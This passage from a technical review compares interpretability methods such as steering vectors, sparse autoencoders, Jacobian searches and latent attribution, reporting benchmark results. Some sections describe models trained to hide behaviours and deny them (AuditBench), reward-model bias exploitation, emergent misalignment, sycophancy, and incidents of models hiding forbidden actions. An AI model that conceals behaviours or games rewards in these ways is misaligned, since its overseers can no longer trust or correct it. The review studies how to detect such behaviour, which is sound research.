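The score is 0 if any rating is 0, such as when a fluent reply is full of the concept but ignores the instruction. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The table gives averages over both models and all layers.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
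|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
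| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction w for both detecting and steering. Its detection score is ReLU(w·h), where h is the activation. During training, it adds w to the activations in proportion to the highest detection scores in the text, and adjusts w to make the example replies more probable. ReFT-r1's steering score was more than twice that of the difference of means.

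The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, as expected of a reading direction. The two SAE rows show the gap between detection and steering more directly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, detection improved greatly but steering became slightly worse.

A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using any activations, so the high detection scores are less impressive than they look. The passages with and without the concept evidently differ in vocabulary, perhaps partly because different models wrote them. Detection is also harder when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 passages without the concept, so that only about 1% contained it, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and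 recall (the share of passages with the concept that the method flags). In the smaller model at layer 10, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means, from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAEs and from 0.77 to 0.16 for PCA. Flagging every passage in the original balanced data would give an F1 of 0.67, so SAEs and PCA were only 0.10 better than that even before the concept was made rare.

AxBench doesn't test PCA at its best. In the main version, Wu and colleagues centred the examples that contain the concept and took their first principal component. Centring removes the shift between these examples and the rest, so the component describes how texts about the concept differ from each other. The version with pairs is supposed to follow Zou and colleagues' procedure, but it pairs the examples at random. The difference between two independent activations has covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance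 of the pooled data. The differences therefore have the same first component as the pooled data, apart from the effect of rescaling each difference to length 1. Random pairing also keeps the differences in topic that cancel in Zou and colleagues' matched pairs.

The concepts are also mostly words and topics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract properties. Prompting may be harder to beat on such concepts than on behaviours. In the Contrastive Covariance Steering tests on Gemma 2 9B, for example, the plain difference of means beat prompting on personality traits but not on AxBench.

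### Better labels or easier concepts?

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, arguing that AxBench had undersold SAEs by relying on poor labels. They relabelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as baseball. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pairing of a latent with a tag by

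score = 2T / (2T + 999F + M)

where T is the share of tagged posts that the latent picks out, M is the share it misses, and F is the share of untagged posts it picks out by mistake. This is the F1 score the latent would have if one post in a thousand had the tag. False alarms therefore count heavily. A latent that picks out 90% of tagged posts and 1% of untagged ones scores 0.15, while one that picks out only 50% of tagged posts but 0.01% of untagged ones scores 0.63.

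Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs. They clamped each latent at 20 strengths and chose its best strength by cross-validation. In Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs scored about as high on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6). This was far above the original SAE scores but below prompting. The procedure didn't work well in Llama 3.1 8B.

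Tuning the strength probably explains little of this gain. Jørgensen and Hansen believe that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. Other implementation details may matter more, since Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun of AxBench also scored well above the published figures.

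The SAEs' scores improved partly because the concepts were easier. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, although it doesn't use latents. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler tags better. LoRA would presumably have improved too, but the comparison uses its score on the original, harder concepts. The difference of means wasn't retested either, so the results don't show that SAEs beat it on the same concepts.

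Some evidence suggests that the labels themselves improved. With the new labels, steering was rated almost as high as prompting for including the concept, but with Neuronpedia's labels it was rated much lower. If the new labels had only named easier concepts, they should have helped prompting as well as steering. The choice of latents also mattered, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old labels.

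That choice is the biggest difference from AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the tags and latents and keep only the best matches. Their results show that some latents have accurate labels and strong effects, but are less useful to someone who wants to control a specific behaviour, such as sycophancy, which may not have a good latent.

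A response can score well even when the steering is fairly crude. With a latent for alcohol clamped, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for China clamped, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

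### MIB: finding one variable in a computation

A steering score doesn't show whether a direction carries the information the model normally uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to solve a task. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter at that position. The aim is to find the part of an activation that holds the position.

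Suppose the right answer to one question is the fourth option, D. In a second question, the options have the letters W to Z and the right answer is the second, X. Copying part of the activation from the second question into the first should make the model answer B if that part holds the right answer's position, or X if it holds the letter. The score is the percentage of question pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. This test avoids the confusion between an answer and its letter that affected the steering vectors for social judgements.

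Mueller and colleagues compare splitting an activation into its raw coordinates, its principal components or the latents of a public SAE. For each split, they train a mask on labelled examples to choose which parts to copy. They also include distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a new set of perpendicular directions specifically to pass the test. As a baseline, they copy the whole activation. The table gives scores averaged over layers.

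| Variable and model | DAS | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer position, simple questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer position, science questions, Gemma | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Answer position, science questions, Llama | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
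| A city's continent, Llama | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country, Gemma | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| A city's country, Llama | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying the one in addition, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| Carrying the one in addition, Llama | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it can choose any directions, while a mask can only select from a fixed list. PCA rotates the coordinates, which helps only if the variable lies along a few components. SAE training doesn't reward giving the position of an answer its own latent. The mask can combine many coordinates, so the good results for raw coordinates don't mean that each coordinate holds one concept.

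There are a few exceptions. PCA was slightly ahead of the raw coordinates for answer position on the science questions. When Mueller and colleagues took the best layer instead of the average, SAEs beat the raw coordinates by one point for a city's continent and for its language in Gemma. PCA did especially badly on the simple questions, perhaps because its components were computed from only about 100 examples.

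DAS wasn't always best. In Gemma, every method performed at about chance level on carrying the one, so the model may not use that variable, or may represent it non-linearly. For the answer letter, as opposed to its position, copying the whole activation at the best layer often worked in 100% of cases, which is easy to achieve once the activation already contains the answer.

MIB provides better evidence than AxBench about what a model uses, but it requires someone to specify the variable and how it affects the answer. This is straightforward for a city's continent and much harder for sycophancy. Searching for directions by their effects can also find misleading ones, like Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward direction. Mueller and colleagues reduce this risk by searching mostly in the residual stream.

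### Regions instead of directions

PCA and SAEs both describe the whole activation space with one set of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own directions of variation. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), models an activation in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

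where μ_k is the region's centre, the ten columns of W_k are directions within it, and z says how far the activation lies along each. As with whitened SVD, the vectors that read z differ from those that write it. With one direction w and noise covariance Ψ, which is diagonal, the estimate is

z = wᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μ) / (1 + wᵀΨ⁻¹w)

so noisy coordinates count for less in the reading, while changing z still moves the activation along w.

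Shafran and colleagues trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. The regions ranged from a single word in various contexts to broad subjects such as films. In the 8,000-region versions, 61% of sampled regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept such as emotion may therefore occupy several adjacent regions, which a single direction would describe poorly.

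They tested MFA on two of MIB's tasks, using the same kind of mask to choose among the centres and local directions. These scores are higher than the averages above because they correspond roughly to MIB's best layers.

| Variable and model | PCA | SAE | MFA | Raw coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma 2 2B | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language, Gemma | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
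| Country, Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language, Llama | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country, Llama | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Answer position, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat SAEs on all eight comparisons and PCA on all but the last. It even scored slightly higher than DAS for continents. But the comparison with SAEs isn't quite fair, because Shafran and colleagues trained this MFA on the benchmark's own examples, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. The researchers also took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods.

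A result in Gemma suggests why regions help. When the mask could use only the regions' centres, the scores for facts about cities hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Knowing roughly where an activation lies seems to be enough to tell which continent a city is on, while the position of an answer depends on finer differences within a region.

For steering, MFA moves the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

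h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ_k

On Gemma, the median steering score for MFA was roughly twice that for SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, although MFA did poorly at one layer. MFA also beat the difference of means in most settings, but ReFT-r1 and prompting scored higher still. Unlike adding a vector, the MFA intervention removes part of the original activation, half of it at α = 0.5. The test would barely detect this loss, because the models only had to continue the phrase "I think that", and the score covered the concept and fluency but not whether the model followed an instruction.

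### Probing with latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression on raw activations under difficult conditions, such as having few examples or noisy labels. Averaged over datasets, the SAE probes did worse under every condition. The paper tested these conditions because SAEs might make better detectors when training data are poor, since a probe that uses a handful of meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of coordinates.

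SAE probes did best on some individual datasets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding them to a set of ordinary methods, then choosing or combining the best, gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone. SAEs also seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but the researchers found simple methods that worked about as well. Their summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

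Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs that could classify text almost as well as ordinary ones. Even good scores would therefore be weak evidence that an SAE had found the model's own features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a problem closer to practical monitoring, detecting whether a user of Gemma 2 9B intended harm. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked dangerous. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both the training data and the new datasets. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they did clearly worse on the new datasets.

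The SAEs were trained on general text, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions rather than the original activations. These probes also did worse on the new datasets, because the reconstructions had lost information that the original probe used. The small number of latents was therefore not the only problem.

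The SAEs also helped by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probes too. Without the SAEs, the probes might have learned to detect the brackets and done worse on new data.

Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game described earlier, disputes what these experiments show about SAEs, because even a perfect decomposition of activations might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's. He took the size of the gap as a sign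 that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the SAE was poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The loss of information in the SAE's reconstructions supports Nanda on this point, since a perfect SAE would lose none.

### How laboratories have responded

Smith and colleagues published their results in March 2025 and announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Besides the probing experiment, which would not have persuaded them on its own, they cited AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' results, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, and known faults such as absorption. They were most worried that so much work had produced so few convincing successes. They expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and encouraged work on the methods' basic limitations instead of small gains in reconstruction.

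In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Later that month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of SAEs so far. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that fundamental SAE research was still a low priority. According to McDougall and colleagues, the team released the collection in response to a surge of research that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. The team still thought other researchers would benefit from having SAEs.

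Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. For years, it aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that explaining models completely has been difficult, and that translating activations into text is proving more practical.

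Both companies have stopped making the complete decomposition of a model their main aim, but this change wasn't specific to SAEs, and neither has abandoned them. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and includes preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs. Decisions about research priorities also depend on staff, deadlines and what other teams are doing, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments that prompted some of them.

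### Known and unknown behaviours

AxBench, MIB and the probing experiments all start from a concept that has already been named. With examples of that concept, a researcher can use a difference of means, a probe or DAS, and these unsurprisingly beat methods that don't use the examples. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains most of the disagreement about SAEs. They think SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

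The toxic persona latent is a good example. A difference of means would have given OpenAI's researchers one unlabelled vector, but the SAE gave them latents with passages to read, and those passages suggested a villainous character. The brackets in Smith and colleagues' data, which nobody had thought to look for, are a more mundane example.

However, SAEs also need to beat simpler discovery methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose misleading correlations. Marks notes that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a strong alternative for investigating the training data in the auditing game. An auditor who has only the model can't search the training data, but when the data are available, an SAE has to reveal something that searching them would not.

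Marks also sees a use for SAEs that falls between discovery and control, when people know what they want to detect but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, an honest model and one that repeats the user's beliefs give the same answers whenever the user is right. If all the available examples were like that, a difference of means couldn't separate honesty from sycophancy, however many examples there were. A person might still tell the relevant latents apart by reading the passages that activate them most.

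Marks and colleagues had tried this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied on their gender. They read the latents and removed those related to gender, which reduced this reliance without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work too, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise, since anyone willing to put so much work into interpreting a model could collect better examples instead. For sycophancy, better examples would be questions on which the user is wrong, which are easy to find for facts but hard to find for matters of judgement.

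Researchers can use one method to discover a behaviour and another to control it. Lu and colleagues used PCA to find how a model's roles differ, then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means. Similarly, a researcher who suspects a new behaviour after reading an SAE's latents can write contrast data for it, compute the difference of means, and test on new prompts whether that vector or the latent's decoder direction gives better control.

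## Can directions be found from their effects instead?

PCA, whitened SVD and SAEs find directions in recorded activations, so researchers have to test separately whether those directions affect behaviour. Researchers can instead search for the changes to an activation that most affect later layers, then try to work out what those changes mean. A direction found this way is certain to affect later layers, but the effect may have little to do with behaviour.

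### The directions a model is most sensitive to

Choose a source layer and a later target layer. If we add a small vector θ to an activation at the source, the activations at the target change by approximately

change at the target ≈ Jθ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the target coordinates with respect to the source coordinates. The first right singular vector of J is the direction of length 1 that makes ‖Jθ‖ as large as possible. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, whereas SVD of the Jacobian finds the direction to which later layers respond most. It needs no labels and works with a single prompt.

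Computing J in full takes one backward pass for every target coordinate, which means thousands of passes. Power iteration finds the leading singular vectors without doing this:

1. Start with a random direction v of length 1 at the source layer.
2. Compute Jv, the effect on the target of a small push along v.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, using an ordinary backward pass, to get JᵀJv.
4. Rescale this to length 1 and return to step 2.

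Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular vector by sᵢ², the square of its singular value. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, the part along the first direction grows 2.25 times as much as the part along the second in each round, and 58 times as much over five rounds. If they are 3 and 2.9, it grows only 1.4 times as much over five rounds, and the result is still a mixture of the two directions. To find several directions at once, one starts with several vectors and makes them perpendicular again after every round.

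In tests on Qwen3 models, five rounds of about three passes each were enough, a reported total of about 15 passes per layer pair. Mapping every pair of layers in Qwen3 8B for one prompt took about half an hour on a single server with eight A100 chips. The singular values were nearly equal beyond roughly the fifth direction, so those directions were individually noisy.

### Which behaviours appear

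The method worked best when a model had an ability it wasn't using, or could easily have given either of two responses. In one test, Qwen3 1.7B Base saw arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after examples that gave only the final answer. It followed the pattern by guessing an answer, and was right about 6% of the time. Steering with the best direction from a search of 378 layer pairs made it write out the steps and raised its accuracy to 90%. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, on further problems when steered with that direction and with one other.

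| Problems | Layer 7 to 25 | Layer 9 to 18 | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as the original | 80.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 71.2 | 68.8 | 0 |
| Three variables instead of two | 85.0 | 90.0 | 6.2 |
| Several operations in a row | 83.8 | 90.0 | 11.2 |
| Word problems, easy | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Word problems, hard | 68.0 | 54.0 | 79.0 |

The model could already multiply numbers directly with 97.5% accuracy, so steering changed how it approached the problems rather than teaching it arithmetic. Steering reduced accuracy on hard word problems, perhaps because the steering strength suited the shorter format. The first direction seems fairly specific to arithmetic. Without steering, activations on the original type of problem extended 3.7 times as far along it as along random directions, compared with 0.6 times on word problems without maths. For the second direction,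 the ratios were 2.2 and 5.4, so it may represent answering questions in general.

Another test looked for directions that affect corrigibility in Qwen3 14B. A direction found from one prompt changed the model's answers more than a difference of means from 150 prompts. However, the direction had an advantage because it was chosen from 12 for performing best on the test prompts. At high strengths it often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the difference of means never did.

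On code and stories, most directions changed only the style or format. Singular values were also a poor guide to behaviour, because some lower-ranked directions changed the next-token probabilities more than the first one did. Even large changes in those probabilities sometimes only altered the formatting or produced one nonsensical token before a normal answer. One low-ranked direction sometimes made Qwen3 8B refuse to write a harmless letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. Nobody would have expected this from the prompt, so a person still has to read the steered replies to learn what a direction does.

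The mismatch arises partly because ‖Jθ‖ gives every target coordinate equal weight, so a change in a few coordinates with very large values can outweigh a smaller change that alters the reply. The Jacobian also describes only one prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a whole model's output almost exactly, but only for one given input. Steering applies a much larger push to many other inputs, so the response may differ.

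### Searching with larger pushes

An earlier method avoids the assumption that effects are linear. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner train a steering vector to cause the largest possible change downstream. In its simplest form, the search looks for the direction θ of length 1 that maximises

‖Δ(Rθ)‖

where R is the size of the push and Δ is the resulting change at the target layer. When R is small, Δ(Rθ) is approximately RJθ, and the answer is the first right singular vector of the Jacobian. With a larger R, the search can find directions whose effects the Jacobian underestimates.

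A single prompt was enough to find varied and meaningful behaviours. Mack and Turner report that random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the model's normal reply, if they had any effect. Directions with large effects are therefore unusual, but a given behaviour can have many of them. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with one vector that made a small Qwen chat model write code and found hundreds more that did the same, all perpendicular to it and to each other.

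A single "write code" direction could hardly explain this. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors were equally close to that direction, each would have a cosine of at most 0.035 with it, and a push along any of them would have to be about 28 times as long as a push along the direction itself to have the same effect. Either the model has many mechanisms that lead it to write code, or large pushes trigger code in ways that a linear description doesn't capture.

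Like PCA, SVD of the Jacobian can only return perpendicular directions, so it blends directions that overlap. If two directions 60° apart have equally strong effects, and those effects are perpendicular at the target, the first right singular vector lies halfway between the two directions, and steering with it produces both effects.

*Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's follow-up, tries to separate such directions by using the curvature of the response. It averages the change at the target over several prompts and approximates it by

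Δ(Rθ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

where each vⱼ is a direction to push along, uⱼ is the change it causes, and αⱼ is its strength. If σ(x) = x and the directions are perpendicular, this is SVD of the Jacobian. Mack also tried x² and eˣ − 1, which allow directions that aren't perpendicular. In a test of one behaviour, refusal, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponential version generalised best to new prompts and the exact linear version worst. The advantage was cheap, since finding 512 directions with the exponential version took 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian. But the score used only the logits of two possible opening words, and Mack judged the fluency of the replies informally.

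That test also found many directions for the same behaviour. At least 240 of the 512 had a similar effect, and the average absolute cosine between pairs was 0.36. Steering with their average worked better than steering with a typical one, but not better than steering with the best, so they don't seem to be noisy copies of one true direction.

### Changing the weights first

A related search lets the whole model change before looking for a vector. It trains LoRA adapters, the small additions to a model's weights, to move the output probabilities away from the original model's. Because this alone would produce gibberish, the training also rewards confident predictions. The steering vector is then a difference of means:

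v = mean(h with the adapters) − mean(h without them)

The adapters take the place of contrast data, and nobody has to name a behaviour in advance.

In a test with 20 such adapters on Qwen1.5 14B, a language model described how each adapter changed the replies to 96 new prompts, then did the same for the corresponding steering vector. The similarity between the two descriptions ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86. The top five vectors counted as linear, steerable and interpretable, but only the three that controlled follow-up questions, empathy and preachiness were cleanly steerable. A fourth seemed to introduce an extra character into the conversation, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text. The fifth made Qwen identify itself as an AI more often, but did not generalise well.

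The figure of five in 20 is rough, because the similarity scores span a narrow range and have no chance baseline. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but adding its vector did not. A change in weights can therefore produce a consistent behaviour that adding a single vector can't reproduce.

### Do models respond more to meaningful directions?

The searches above find directions with large effects, which researchers then try to interpret. Sensitivity tests instead start with directions that are supposed to mean something and measure whether the model responds more to them than to random directions. The idea is that a model with many overlapping features has to suppress small disturbances, because they are mostly interference, but should suppress a change along a real feature less.

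Whether SAE directions have larger effects than random ones depends on how the random directions are chosen. Daniel (2024) pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small along SAE decoder directions and measured the change in next-token probabilities over about 2 million tokens. Every type of SAE direction had a larger average effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. When the random directions were instead differences between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones, directions from sparser SAEs still had larger effects, but others had smaller ones. Daniel notes that the sparser SAEs' directions may be closer to the leading principal components, in which case the test would partly measure variance again.

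A later test added differences of means between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, each computed from 30 matched prompts per class. The test rotated activations in early layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B towards each direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured the resulting change near the end of the model. Rotating towards a difference of means had a strong effect at much smaller angles than rotating towards a random direction. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, whether the latents were active on the original prompt, active on the opposite class or chosen at random.

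This is evidence that the model responds differently to the contrast directions, and evidence against the view that each latent is a basic unit of the model's computation. But English and Mandarin differ in many ways, so their difference of means may combine hundreds of latents. A single latent could have less effect and still be a real feature. The results also cover only three contrasts, none of them a behaviour like sycophancy.

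The flat response to small pushes is also a problem for the Jacobian. If a direction has little effect until the push passes some threshold, the derivative at zero will underestimate its effect during steering.

### Averaging the effect on particular words

One way to deal with dependence on a single prompt is to average the Jacobian over many. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages the Jacobian from that layer to the last one over 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens. If J̄ is this average and u is the unembedding vector of a word, the word's direction is

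v = J̄ᵀu

For a given word, a small push along its direction v raises the word's logit faster, on average across contexts, than an equal push in any other direction. Unlike singular vectors, each of these directions is labelled by the word whose logit it raises. Averaging also favours words the model is likely to produce in many contexts over words that matter in only one.

The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the activation's component for "soccer" with that for "rugby". In swaps like this, the new word reached the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials. They then split ordinary concept vectors, built by averaging activations, into two parts each. The part made of a few word directions had only 6–7% of the squared length but succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with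 5% for the remainder rescaled to the same length.

A direction can therefore account for most of a concept's activation difference but do little to make the model name the concept. Word directions also explained at most 10% of the variance in ordinary activations, so PCA would be unlikely to rank them highly. The naming test is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. Their reasoning experiments are stronger evidence. In the middle layers, swapping an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself.

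*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, reports a partial replication in Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests on translation and misspelled words worked, but tests on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the model is smaller or the replication had errors. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The review recommends the lens for generating hypotheses and expects many false positives. It also points out that suppressing a word's direction may only stop the model from saying that word.

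For behaviours, the main limitation is that each direction corresponds to a single token, and no single token means "gives up a correct answer under pressure". The lens did find "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which would have been a useful clue for an auditor.

### Attribution: which latents contributed to this reply?

An investigator who already has examples of a behaviour can replace the general question of what a direction affects with a narrower one: how much did it contribute to these particular replies? Attribution estimates this for every latent at once. In OpenAI's version, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, begin with the loss L, which is low when the model gives a reply a high probability. They ask how much L would rise if a latent's projection fell back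 to its average value. Testing this separately for 2 million latents would be too expensive, so they use the gradient g of L with respect to the activation a:

attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and ā is the average activation. Suppose one latent's projection is 2 above its average and g·d is −0.3. Its attribution is 0.6, so returning it to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6. A second latent whose projection is 5 above its average but whose g·d is zero has an attribution of zero, although ranking by activation would put it first.

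Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this score over the tokens of the prompt, once for a reply that shows the behaviour and once for a reply that doesn't, and take the difference. Because the prompt is the same for both replies, the activations on its tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. A simple difference in activations at those tokens would be zero for every latent.

They tested the method on two models. One showed emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they steered with the 100 latents ranked highest by attribution and compared these with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one, as in the search for the toxic persona latent. For both models,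 the attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The result supports choosing latents by their estimated effects, but part of the improvement may come from using a different contrast. Attribution compared two replies from one model, which match more closely than the two models compared in the activation ranking. Either way, attribution has the practical advantage of not requiring an aligned version of the model.

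In both studies, steering with the same latent had the largest effect of any tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it was most active on emotionally charged political writing and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme replies. Flattering a user and recommending a crime may share a mechanism in this model, or an extreme tone may be enough for a reply to be graded as bad on both scales. Comparing the text of the steered replies with that of the original bad ones, as well as their grades, would help to distinguish these explanations.

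The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the projection returns to average. If a latent's effect has levelled off, the gradient is near zero and attribution misses the latent, even if removing it would change the reply. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along the path between the projection's current and average values, but it needs more computation.

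### Directions in the weights

SVD can also be applied to a model's weights, without any prompts. The leading singular vectors of a weight matrix show which input directions it amplifies most and which output directions they map to. In 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture computed these vectors for GPT-2 Medium and listed the tokens each one pointed towards. One attention head had separate directions for recordings, newspapers and social media. The researchers judged about 70–80% of the top 50 directions in later layers interpretable, and found no such themes in random matrices.

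The judgements were subjective, and the first singular vector usually pointed towards very common words. Many singular values were also close together, which makes the individual vectors unstable. More importantly, a large singular value shows only that one matrix strongly amplifies a direction. This may have little effect on the reply, because activations may rarely contain that direction or later layers may not use the matrix's output.

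Fine-tuning offers a more targeted use. If an auditor has a model from before and after fine-tuning, the change in each weight matrix has its own SVD:

W(after) − W(before) = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

One recent auditing method keeps only the first term for each matrix and adds it to the original model. Ideally, this term contains a hidden behaviour, while the later terms contain the effects of training the model to conceal it.

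The test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. Each shortened model answered 15 questions inviting it to describe its quirks, and GPT-5 then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18–38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. The difference may come from how well the models could describe their own behaviour. Before the concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations.

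These results don't confirm that the first term holds the behaviour and the others the concealment. Dropping terms also makes the overall change smaller, and that alone might weaken the concealment. Shrinking the full change by the same amount would control for this. The method also found nothing in a model with 52 biases when it kept only one term per matrix. With two or three terms, the investigator identified three of the biases, and with three terms it also suspected that reward models were involved. An auditor doesn't know in advance how many hidden behaviours a model has, so there is no obvious number of terms to keep.
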